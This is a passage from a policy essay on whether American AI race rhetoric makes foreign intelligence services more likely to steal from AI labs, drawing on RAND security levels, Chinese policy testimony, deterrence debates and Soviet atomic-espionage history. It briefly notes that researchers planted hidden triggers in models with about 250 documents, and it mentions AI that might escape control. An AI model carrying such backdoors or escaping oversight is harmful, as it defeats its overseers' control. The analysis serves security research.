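Foreign technology clearly affects what engineers ask for. Soviet planners compared every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it, and again during design. China's science diplomats do something similar when they report breakthroughs. But this evidence is about technical news. An engineer comparing two radars needs specifications, which a politician's claim that radar will decide the next war doesn't provide.

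Published information also helps staff turn a vague wish into a request that a collector can act on. This is well documented in the Soviet case, where the VPK's lists named companies, people and conferences. Today, a budget that names an AI contractor or a report on which lab leads in which method could help in the same way.

Hawkish speeches seem most likely to matter when leaders rank intelligence requirements and set budgets. A president or party leader who believes that AI will decide the balance of power can raise its priority without a request from engineers. American rules explicitly allow this, and Chinese leaders presumably have at least as much freedom. There is no public record of any government raising the priority of AI labs because of a foreign speech.

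Public statements about AI labs could also influence which targets are chosen. An intelligence officer who reads that labs have weak security may try them first. A contractor who reads that they hold the most valuable technology in the world may break in without being asked. The i-Soon case documents this kind of speculative hacking, but nothing in it shows that American speeches influenced the company's choice of targets.

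Rhetoric probably matters least when customers evaluate what the service collects. Engineers can test whether a stolen method or model works, and speeches praising it don't change the result. If a service learns that something it stole on a politician's advice is useless, it may be more sceptical next time.

The 1985 account ranks the 100 largest American defence contractors by the value of their contracts and by how often Soviet requirements named them, which allows a rough check on whether collectors follow a foreign government's spending. The six largest contractors were all among the ten that the Soviets named most often. However, the chemical company Du Pont was 80th by contract value and tenth on the Soviet list, while Tenneco was eighth by value and only 31st on the list. The Soviets seem to have chosen companies for the technology they needed, which was often but not always at the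 companies where the Pentagon spent the most.

### What a higher priority buys

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research organisation RAND, gives the clearest public estimate of what different levels of effort look like. It uses interviews with security experts to define five categories of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and matches each to one of five security levels (SL1 to SL5). The second-highest category covers a leading service's ordinary work, and the highest covers its top priorities.

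| | Standard operation by a leading service | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 people | About 1,000 people |
| Time | A year | Several years |
| Budget | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Frequency | Top cyber powers can run over 100 a year | A handful |
| Matching defence | SL4, which is likely to stop most of these operations | SL5, which could plausibly stop most of them |
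| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |

These figures are rough thresholds on a continuous scale, and no service has published how its own priorities correspond to them. They still show how much a top ranking could matter, since the budget rises a hundredfold and the staff may have knowledge years ahead of anything public.

A top ranking can also change which tools a service is willing to risk. States collect zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. A service can reuse one it already has at little extra cost, but each use may reveal the flaw and ruin it for other operations. A service might therefore save its best zero-days for a few top targets. For those targets, it might also accept the diplomatic damage from an exposed agent, or wait years for a recruit to reach a useful position.

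Moving from one category to the next is very expensive for a lab. At SL4, it has to put critical protections into hardware and accept slower work. At SL5, it must keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Work on SL5 has since advanced, and a first set of requirements for AI data centres was published in 2026 as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

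*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same attacker categories to training methods and lists 44 ways to steal those methods. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about human sources, and thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

A higher priority therefore matters most for things that a lab already guards well. A foreign service doesn't need a thousand people to learn a training method from a careless former employee. But if the lab has reached SL4, a decision in Beijing to make its weights one of a handful of top targets could make theft possible. Most rhetoric would not have to raise a lab's priority that far to do harm. Moving a poorly defended lab from a service's minor interests to its ordinary workload might be enough.

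### What China wants from American AI

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) found that China's central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Long-standing anxieties about falling behind in technology, the Communist Party's concern for its own survival, and tension with other great powers made this easier. Zeng warned that the approach could backfire by turning China's AI industry inward.

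Zeng's argument is about domestic persuasion, not spying, but it is relevant to where intelligence requirements come from. If Beijing tells provinces and companies that AI is a matter of national security, more of them will want AI technology and expect help getting it. Some of that demand could reach the intelligence services, as Soviet designers' requests once did. Chinese leaders' own statements would then have made American labs a higher priority, independently of anything American speakers said.

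In September 2025 Helen Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that China's leaders did not seem especially "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon. She pointed to the government's "AI Plus" plan for putting AI to practical use. She also said China was developing general-purpose AI, and a few companies, such as DeepSeek, were betting on ever larger models.

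Chan testified in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. That same month, Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, told the US-China commission that the two countries were racing toward different goals. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) describes American companies as pursuing the most capable system at almost any cost, and China as trying to get cheap, good-enough models to as many users as possible.

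The case that China is pursuing wide adoption of AI is stronger than the case that it has a secret AGI programme, but it is not conclusive. All three witnesses study Chinese policy from outside, at Washington research centres, and two work at the same one. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly as models improve. Kuiken's advice to prepare for surprise is reasonable, though it isn't evidence that a surprise is coming.

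Whether China is racing for AGI or seeking wide adoption affects what it would steal more than whether it would steal. A government racing for AGI would want the newest weights and the labs' research plans, while one seeking wide adoption would care more about methods that make models cheaper to train and run. A government focused on adoption could still use a stolen frontier model, by distilling it to make a cheaper one quickly.

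Lohn thought that, until recently, China had only limited motives to steal AI. Chinese authorities block American AI services, and American companies refuse to offer them there. As of April 2026, according to the US commerce secretary, China had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. Beijing may fear depending on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis. It also has reason to worry that a foreign model, even a stolen one, might contain its makers' political views or a hidden trigger. Researchers have planted such triggers with as few as 250 documents.

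Yet China has sought to acquire the technology. Lohn cites its efforts to recruit researchers, billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, and accusations from the three leading American developers that Chinese groups trained on their models' outputs. He calls the incentives "mixed". China's motive seems limited mainly when it comes to breaking in and copying a model, which is riskier than hiring someone or using a customer account.

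He gave three reasons why this was changing. The best models had become useful for hacking, so a stolen copy would help an intelligence service directly. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public, so China could not simply try it. Labs had also compiled lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable even to a service with no interest in AI.

The argument about withheld models is the weakest of the three. Lohn said that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do, but a service can learn a good deal from published tests or from someone with authorised access. Anthropic has since made part of this information public. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), it announced that it was releasing Fable 5.2 to general users with strong safeguards and offering the same underlying model, as Mythos 5.2, to approved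 organisations. A thief would now be more interested in obtaining the version without the safeguards than in finding out what the model can do.

All three reasons come from what the models can do and how the companies handle them, and none depends on hawkish framing. A hawkish speech could still speed up a decision to collect on technology that was already an attractive target.

AI may also make target rankings matter less. They matter because skilled people are scarce, but Lohn warned that AI could let Chinese hackers pursue more targets at once. If software does most of the work, a service could attack a lab it once would have ranked too low to pursue.

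Beijing guards its own technology against the same methods. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law extended protection to high-technology data and gave companies stricter duties, according to Grey Dynamics' *China's Intelligence Community*. In June 2026, Global Times reported, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign spies were recruiting people online to photograph and measure exhibits at military and technology shows. The ministry worried that scraps of public information become revealing once someone collects and analyses them, much as the VPK's collectors did with conference papers. Neither measure is specific to AI labs, so they are evidence that Beijing is concerned about technology in general, not that it gives AI special priority.

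China's promises to foreign governments seem to have had little lasting effect on its demand for trade secrets. In 2015 President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that China would stop stealing trade secrets to help its companies. Toner said the consensus was that the spying stopped but started again a few months later.

### Russia and other services

Russia still has the GRU, which was often the better technical collector in Soviet times. But Russia has far fewer companies than China that could turn stolen training methods into a competitive model, so its industry would probably generate fewer requests. Its military and intelligence services could still want a model that finds software flaws.

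The same reasoning applies to North Korea. RAND cites an older estimate that the country's cyber forces reportedly received 10–20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million. For a government with no large AI industry, a model's immediate use in hacking may matter more than any promise about AGI. Such a government also doesn't have to reach the lab first, because it could buy from a contractor or work for an ally, as the East European services did when they collected for Moscow in return for economic concessions.

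## What race rhetoric tells a rival and how it may respond

Altman wrote his July 2024 article for readers in Washington, but people in Beijing could read it too. A month later, in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), the writer Grace Werner said she thought AI companies aimed their warnings about China at American security officials and regulators. She then considered what China's leaders might conclude if they believed those warnings.

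The companies claim, in Werner's summary, that whoever leads in AI will control information, economic development and scientific research, perhaps irreversibly. Chinese leaders who accepted this, and who knew their country was behind, would expect permanent subjugation to countries with better AI. Werner compared this to the fear of another "century of humiliation", the Chinese name for the hundred years from the 1840s in which foreign powers repeatedly defeated the country. A government with that fear would try to catch up by any means it had, including espionage and theft of model weights. If it decided it couldn't catch up, it might try to halt its rivals' AI development by disrupting production of advanced chips, or even by invading Taiwan, which makes most of them.

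She expected the process to reinforce itself, because the harder China tried, the more justified Western governments would feel in treating AI as a security matter.

Werner didn't want China to catch up, and she shared the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals lead in it. She also understood why the companies used race rhetoric, since competition with China was "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning support from both American parties. She thought such rhetoric would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed to AI while Washington lagged, but China was about a year behind on public benchmarks at the time.

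Every step of her argument is conditional, and she gave no evidence that an American article had changed any Chinese official's decision. She also conceded that other things mattered far more to whether China caught up, including Meta's release of its model weights, the field's habit of sharing methods, and China's large supply of engineers. This concession makes theft more plausible, because if Chinese labs already knew roughly how to build the best models, the weights were the main thing they lacked.

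The weakest step in the argument is from falling behind to being subjugated. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence. A country with superior AI couldn't rehearse destroying every enemy missile under real conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, random movements and control systems cut off from outside networks. The country with superior AI therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear power, or force it to give way on anything it cared about enough. Chinese leaders who trust their nuclear arsenal can believe that AI is extremely valuable without expecting anyone to subjugate them.

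Werner's argument explains why a rival might become desperate enough to take large risks, but a rival can also steal without being afraid. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, pointed out in the same collection that China might be content to let Americans reach AGI first and expect to make better use of it afterwards. China would then be relying on American labs' work, so attacking them would be counterproductive, but spying on them would presumably be a priority.

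### Value, intent and location

A foreign government can infer from a hawkish speech about AI that the technology is valuable, that the speaker's country intends to dominate others with it, and that particular companies hold it. The government can believe any one of these without the others.

Rhetoric about the value of AI affects how much a successful theft seems to be worth, even when the rhetoric isn't hawkish. A reader in Beijing who believed the predictions about medicine in Amodei's 2024 essay would want the technology for that reason alone.

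The message about intent makes a desirable technology look like a danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite the same essay, in which Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" for democracies and an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They thought such language gave the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry about their security. A government that expects to be dominated may accept more risk in an espionage operation, because a diplomatic scandal seems minor by comparison. But the same fear could also lead to responses other than espionage, such as spending more on its own chips or on ways to destroy American data centres.

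A foreign service can learn from the message about location where to look and sometimes how easy the job would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would need only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, to spy on AI projects at most companies. A foreign reader had reason to think they were well informed, because Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied training data to the leading labs. A foreign service can also check such a claim by testing a lab's defences. Claims about value and intent are much harder to check, and how far a rival believes them depends on why it thinks the speaker is making them.

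### How much should an announcement change a rival's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show how a rival might interpret race rhetoric. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20% chance that AI will be decisive, meaning that it will settle the balance of power between countries. The US government then announces a Manhattan Project for AGI, as the congressional commission recommended. The Chinese leaders think such an announcement is 60% likely if AI will be decisive, because American officials would probably have seen evidence of it, and 20% likely if it won't be, because governments sometimes overreact.

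In 100 imagined worlds, AI is decisive in 20, and Washington makes the announcement in 12 of those. AI is not decisive in the other 80, and Washington makes the announcement in 16 of those. AI is therefore decisive in 12 of the 28 worlds with an announcement, so the leaders' belief that AI is decisive should rise from 20% to about 43%.

The result depends on the announcement being three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If companies would have lobbied successfully for the project either way, the announcement is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and the belief should stay at 20%. If the leaders think there is an even chance that lobbying explains the announcement, the belief rises only a little.

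| Rival's situation | Belief before | Chance of announcement if AI is decisive | Chance of announcement if it is not | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced, takes Washington to be sincere | 20% | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Unconvinced, half suspects lobbying | 20% | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Unconvinced, sure it is lobbying | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Already convinced | 90% | 60% | 20% | 96% |

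The numbers are invented, and no one has measured the real ones, but the example shows why the same announcement could matter a great deal to one rival and hardly at all to another. Suppose a lab's weights are worth 100 units to a thief if AI proves decisive and 10 if it does not. For the unconvinced rival that trusts Washington's sincerity, the announcement raises the expected value of stealing them from 28 to about 49, which might be enough to move the lab up an intelligence service's list of priorities. For the rival that was already convinced, it raises the value only from 91 to about 97.

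A rival can also learn from silence. AI is decisive in only eight of the 72 worlds with no announcement, so a rival that expected an announcement and heard none should lower its belief that AI is decisive from 20% to about 11%, unless the silence looks like deliberate secrecy. Repetition adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten executives have all read the same essay and repeat its argument, an analyst in Beijing should not count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

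The effect of American race rhetoric depends heavily on how important Chinese leaders already believe AI to be. The accounts of Chinese policy by Toner and Chan suggest that they started out giving it fairly little weight, in which case American speeches could do a lot of harm. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue instead that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert to AI's strategic importance as their American counterparts. If Chinese analysts are that alert, they learned little from the speeches.

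Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, falls somewhere between these positions in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. He also warns that spying on a lab reveals more about what it is building than about how the result will affect the balance of power. A rival can find a claim about that effect in an American speech, though the claim may not be reliable.

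Speeches probably influence a rival most while nobody knows what the technology can do. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argued that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the dangerous one, because states are then most likely to misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. As models improve, a rival can judge more from what they do and rely less on American predictions.

### Cheap talk and costly action

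Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Listeners should discount it when the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. A costly signal is an action that would leave someone worse off if they didn't believe the claim, so they would avoid it. The third row of the table is pure cheap talk.

This is a problem for Werner's argument, because she attributed much of the race rhetoric to companies' interest in government money, market position and favourable regulation. Chinese analysts who agreed with her would discount the rhetoric, and it would not lead to theft in the way she argued. Her argument could still hold if the analysts are worse than she is at spotting self-interest, or if they decide that the speakers are sincere as well as self-interested. Werner thought that early writings by Altman and Amodei showed a deep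 conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest.

Because promises and threats are easy to make, a rival may also disbelieve sincere ones. Katzke and Futerman treat a public promise of restraint as a relatively weak commitment, because a country that breaks it risks little more than its reputation. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington could mistake a serious threat over AI for a bluff.

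By this test, most of what the United States has said about an AGI race is weak evidence of what it believes. Trump's comparison of the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project came with no new money. Export controls are stronger evidence because they reduce American chipmakers' sales, and China did respond to them. Werner lists China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a new $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Beijing announced the fund in May 2024, before any of that year's four American texts appeared, so the texts can't have caused it. This is a small piece of evidence that China reacts to what Washington does, though the response Werner describes was industrial policy rather than spying.

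Spending can be ambiguous too. A large AGI budget could reflect good lobbying as much as official conviction, because taxpayers fund the subsidies and companies profit from them. A rival would find it harder to dismiss measures that the companies would dislike, such as strict security at their own expense.

### Would a single project attract more theft?

A centralized American AGI project would signal much more commitment than any speech. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one such project with several competing ones. They concluded that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that China would be more motivated to steal them, and that it wasn't clear which effect would be larger.

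A single project could be more secure than several because it has fewer separate systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably access to the government's best protection. But Hadshar and Davidson gave reasons to doubt that the advantage would be large. The government could provide or require strong security at several companies instead. A project that grew quickly could also have more people and buildings to protect than all the companies it replaced. If three labs with 100 employees each became one project with 1,000, a foreign service would have more than three times as many people to try to recruit.

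They also thought a single project might provoke attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. Attackers would get a weaker model at that stage, which would limit the damage somewhat. But they weren't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous, whether or not the government centralized the work.

Centralizing AI development would probably do more to stop thieves with few resources than to stop China, which has the skill to overcome higher barriers and the strongest motive to try. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralization would be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they described their work as a rough research note.

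In the online discussion that followed, a reader objected that the authors had compared a more capable central project with less capable separate ones. For equally capable models, the reader argued, the incentive to steal is the same however many projects there are, and the central project is better guarded, so centralization should make theft less likely. The authors answered that the decision to centralize would change China's behaviour, because Beijing would see it as a sign that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate. The reader found this plausible but thought such a reaction would come from social proof or rivalry for its own sake, not rational self-interest, and suggested replacing "incentive" with "motivation", which the authors did.

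They may have given up the word too easily. The reader's argument works if Beijing can see exactly how capable the models are. If it has to guess, the American government's willingness to spend enormous sums on them is evidence of their value, as in the worked example, and a rational government would take that into account. The same model could also be more threatening if a state that wants to dominate controls it than if a company sells subscriptions to it. Incentives can therefore rise even when capability doesn't, but the increase shrinks as foreign services learn more about the models.

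The government's reason for centralizing would matter as well. If Washington set up a project to make AI safe, and Beijing believed that was its purpose, the project would be much weaker evidence that Washington intended to dominate. The authors thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

### If theft succeeds, and if it fails

Katzke and Futerman argued that a race for superintelligence defeats itself even if the people who favour it are right about everything else. They assumed, as advocates of racing do, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, want to survive and understand what is at stake. A rival that accepts this cannot ignore an American project. If its spies can steal the research and the weights, it keeps up at little cost and the United States loses the lead it was racing for. If they can't,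 the rival faces a threat to its survival and may attack the project before it is finished.

Katzke and Futerman considered and rejected three ways out of this dilemma. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there is no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that size would show up in its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or the rival might expect to win and see no need to attack, but that requires a very close contest, with no time to spare for safety.

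The choice is less stark in practice than in their argument. Theft can partly succeed, leaving a rival a few months behind and uneasy but not desperate. Even complete success may not help enough, since a country short of chips may be unable to compete with the same model. And if AI's military advantages arrive gradually, the rival never has to choose at a single moment. Even so, the dilemma exposes a gap in many calls for better security, which overlook that a government will still want a technology it considers vital after failing to steal it.

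*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both sides would race harder if no one could steal the winner's weights. The possibility of theft makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening, so removing it raises the stakes for both.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked advocates of a race what they would do after winning it. Gwern argued that a country that built AGI a year or two before China would show everyone that it was possible, and others would then try to borrow, steal or imitate it before it was too late. On this view, the pressure to steal is greatest after a visible success, because that success is far better evidence of AI's value than any speech.

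Katzke and Futerman, who didn't think a race was inevitable, modelled the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. A country then does better to hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 8 points, that threshold would rise to a third. Talk of dominance makes a rival less confident that the other side will hold back, and a rival that plans to race has more use for what it can steal.

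### Would a rival resort to sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues made the best-known case that a rival would do more than steal. They agreed that AI is a matter of national security but opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argued that China would not sit idle while the United States built a system that could overpower China or escape everyone's control. A desert compound for the project would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack, and many of the best researchers available to staff it would be Chinese nationals.

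*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It argues that the AI powers are already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on inspections, building data centres far from cities, and making clear in advance what they would do at each stage of a crisis.

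One proposed ladder of escalation starts with espionage, which includes spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings. The next rung includes both the theft of model weights and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. Above these come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally a wider conflict. It is unclear whether the other side would see theft as a step towards sabotage. A lab that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the aim was to copy the weights or to damage them, and its government might respond to the more alarming possibility.

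Their advice on security is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. He wanted labs to keep China out, whereas they considered "superpower-proof" security implausible and preferred to protect models against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Stopping a superpower could take years of extreme effort. It would also mean removing or isolating many foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and it would alarm Beijing, which might see the new defences as a sign of a bid for dominance. They thought publicly releasing weights that could help someone build a biological weapon might be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because anyone could then use the weights and the release would be irreversible.

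The distinction between the two kinds of thief helps set priorities, but it may not hold for long after a theft. China's hacking contractors sell to whoever will pay, and a stolen copy is one more that a terrorist group could steal or buy. The advice is also odd from a lab's point of view. Hendrycks and colleagues counted espionage as one thing that stabilizes the standoff, because it lets each side check whether the other is building something dangerous. But spies who check on a company's plans can also take its training methods.

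Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM's threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. They also worried that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country could get far enough ahead to threaten the other, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. David Abecassis feared that AI systems might improve themselves too quickly for anyone to respond. Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney also questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act at all.

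Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most of these dangers come from building superintelligence, not from their plan for managing it. A small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did the research. Most forecasts put the time from that point to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave rivals time to act. Even if a threat failed to stop a determined rival, it could slow that rival down by forcing it to spend heavily on defences. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to gain time, but it doesn't show that leaders would decide to attack.

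Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. Besides his 70% chance that China comes to fear disempowerment, he gave a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. The first two alone give a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage, which is high for something that could start a war between nuclear powers. These were his own judgements, and he collected strong reasons against each. China might fear escalation or find no clear moment to act. It might also expect to stay close behind, perhaps by stealing weights, and so never need to attack.

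Other researchers have proposed ways to make theft and sabotage less attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win a race or slow progress. A government that talked this way would still tell rivals that AI is important, but it would give them less reason to think it planned to dominate them.

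The argument over sabotage has little effect on the case for espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja remarked that people in intelligence "do not need much excuse to spy on rival AI development", since watching a rival's technology is their job even when the stakes are low. If so, restrained language wouldn't keep foreign services away from AI labs, but it could still affect whether those services treat a lab as a routine target or as one of the few that justify a thousand people and several years of work.

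## Earlier cases from nuclear weapons to China's 2017 AI plan

Saying less in public can also attract a rival's attention. By early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving with the air force, had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, so he knew how busy the field had been. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The physicist Rudolf Peierls told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*.

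### The missing papers

Western physicists had deliberately stopped publishing. Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, had pressed his colleagues early on not to publish their fission results. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Katja Grace that found his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute where Flyorov had worked, dates the disappearance of the papers to the middle of 1940, while *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates it to the end of that year.

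Before the silence, Soviet physicists had gotten technical help from the journals. Peierls had published a way to calculate how much uranium a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to work out that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms, Holloway said in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The silence gave them only a reason to think that someone was taking the bomb seriously.

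Soviet intelligence already knew about this. *Тайна «атомной тетради»* (Builo, 2018), an article in a Russian military history journal, gives dates for the secret police's handling of the news, which can be compared with Holloway's dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Second half of 1940 | Fission papers disappear from Western journals |
| October 1941 | A secret British report that a bomb is feasible reaches Moscow through a spy |
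| March 1942 | The secret police draft a memo for Stalin on the foreign research, but their chief, Lavrenty Beria, holds it back |
| April 1942 | Flyorov writes to Stalin |
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin orders scientists to study whether a uranium bomb is possible |
| 6 October 1942 | Beria sends Stalin the memo |

Holloway gives two reasons why nobody acted on the British report. The German army was driving towards Moscow, and a bomb that might take three years to build could wait. Beria also suspected a trap, because his British agents' information seemed too good.

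If Builo's dates are right, Stalin signed the order eight days before Beria's memo reached him. Beria was also not among the five officials who received the full text, which suggests that the proposal came through the scientists. Sergei Kaftanov, the government's commissioner for science, recalled in 1985 that he and the physicist Abram Ioffe had asked for a nuclear research centre because of Flyorov's warning and a notebook of formulas and diagrams that Soviet troops had captured from a German officer. He said the state planning agency objected but Stalin decided to go ahead.

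Kaftanov was recalling a meeting from more than 40 years earlier, and other accounts give the spies more credit. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* attributes the Kremlin's interest to secret reports about British and American work. Peierls thought it unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. Stalin may not have read it. Dyakov says the fate of the originals of Flyorov's letters to the government is unknown, though one did reach Kaftanov.

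The silence therefore probably helped to start a small research project. An effect on spying is much harder to find, since Moscow had the British report six months before Flyorov wrote. At most, the missing papers could have corroborated that report. They were independent evidence, since British intelligence could hardly have arranged for American journals to drop a subject to deceive Beria. But none of these accounts mentions anyone in his service comparing the report with the missing papers.

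A request for more spying survives from 1944, and it seems to have grown out of earlier spying. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, had spent a month reading roughly 3,000 pages of new material on foreign work. On 29 September he wrote to Beria that research abroad was expanding enormously while the Soviet effort remained unsatisfactory. Beria issued an instruction the same day. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, Merkulov (1944) replied three days later that state security was continuing its efforts to get more detailed information on uranium work abroad. The matching dates fit the usual Soviet pattern, in which the people who used stolen material asked for more of it, but they don't prove that Kurchatov's complaint prompted the instruction.

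The story of the missing papers is better remembered than these details. The Chinese newspaper Global Times has told its readers that a halt in journal articles revealed the Manhattan Project. This overstates what Flyorov's discovery did for Soviet intelligence, but it means Chinese readers know that missing papers can be a clue to secret work.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about whether Stalin answered or just nodded. Stalin had known about the project for years, and Soviet agents had reported that a test was due that month. Holloway finds no sign that Stalin changed his military plans after the conversation.

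Stalin made the bomb his first priority after he saw what it did to Hiroshima. He brought forward his attack on Japanese forces by two days, and on 20 August 1945 he set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. Years of good intelligence and a private remark from Truman had produced nothing like this response. In May, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the bomb in some way, many of them mining uranium.

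The American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, on 11 August, two days after the destruction of Nagasaki. The report was named after the physicist Henry Smyth. Some of its backers thought citizens of a democracy needed the facts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the project's thousands of former employees to have a clear line between what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. He withheld technical details but allowed the report to give the general picture, including which ways of making bomb fuel had worked, because he thought newspapers would soon piece it together.

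The general picture in the Smyth Report was very useful to Soviet planners. The historian Michael Gordin describes the report as a guide to methods of separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project. Peierls also thought it helped Soviet scientists choose between the possible routes.

The published book was more useful than the spies' material in one respect, because everyone could read it. Kurchatov could share the stolen documents with very few people. He passed on some of what he learned without saying where it came from, and earned a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. The Soviet government printed a Russian translation of the book and distributed it so widely that the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn came across a copy in a prison camp.

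Soviet readers also noticed what the Americans tried to take back. The first printing included a sentence about how fission by-products had almost stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working, a problem known as poisoning. The edition that Princeton University Press published a month later left it out. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but put the sentence back. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the text in great detail.

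Hiroshima, rather than the Smyth Report, is the obvious cause of the Soviet crash programme, which began nine days after the report's release. The report did make stolen material easier to use, because engineers who could not see the secret files could still learn how the whole process fitted together. But it could not replace espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, estimate that intelligence saved the Soviet project about a year. Builo estimates that the American drawings saved up to two years.

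For AI labs, a technical report therefore poses a different kind of risk from a hawkish speech. The report can help thieves use what they have stolen, even if it doesn't make them more eager to steal it.

### Reagan's missile shield

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers and other weapons, some based in space, that might shoot down missiles in flight. Most of this technology did not exist. In that respect the speech resembles talk about AGI more closely than the atomic bomb does, since Reagan was announcing that a future invention would transform the balance of power.

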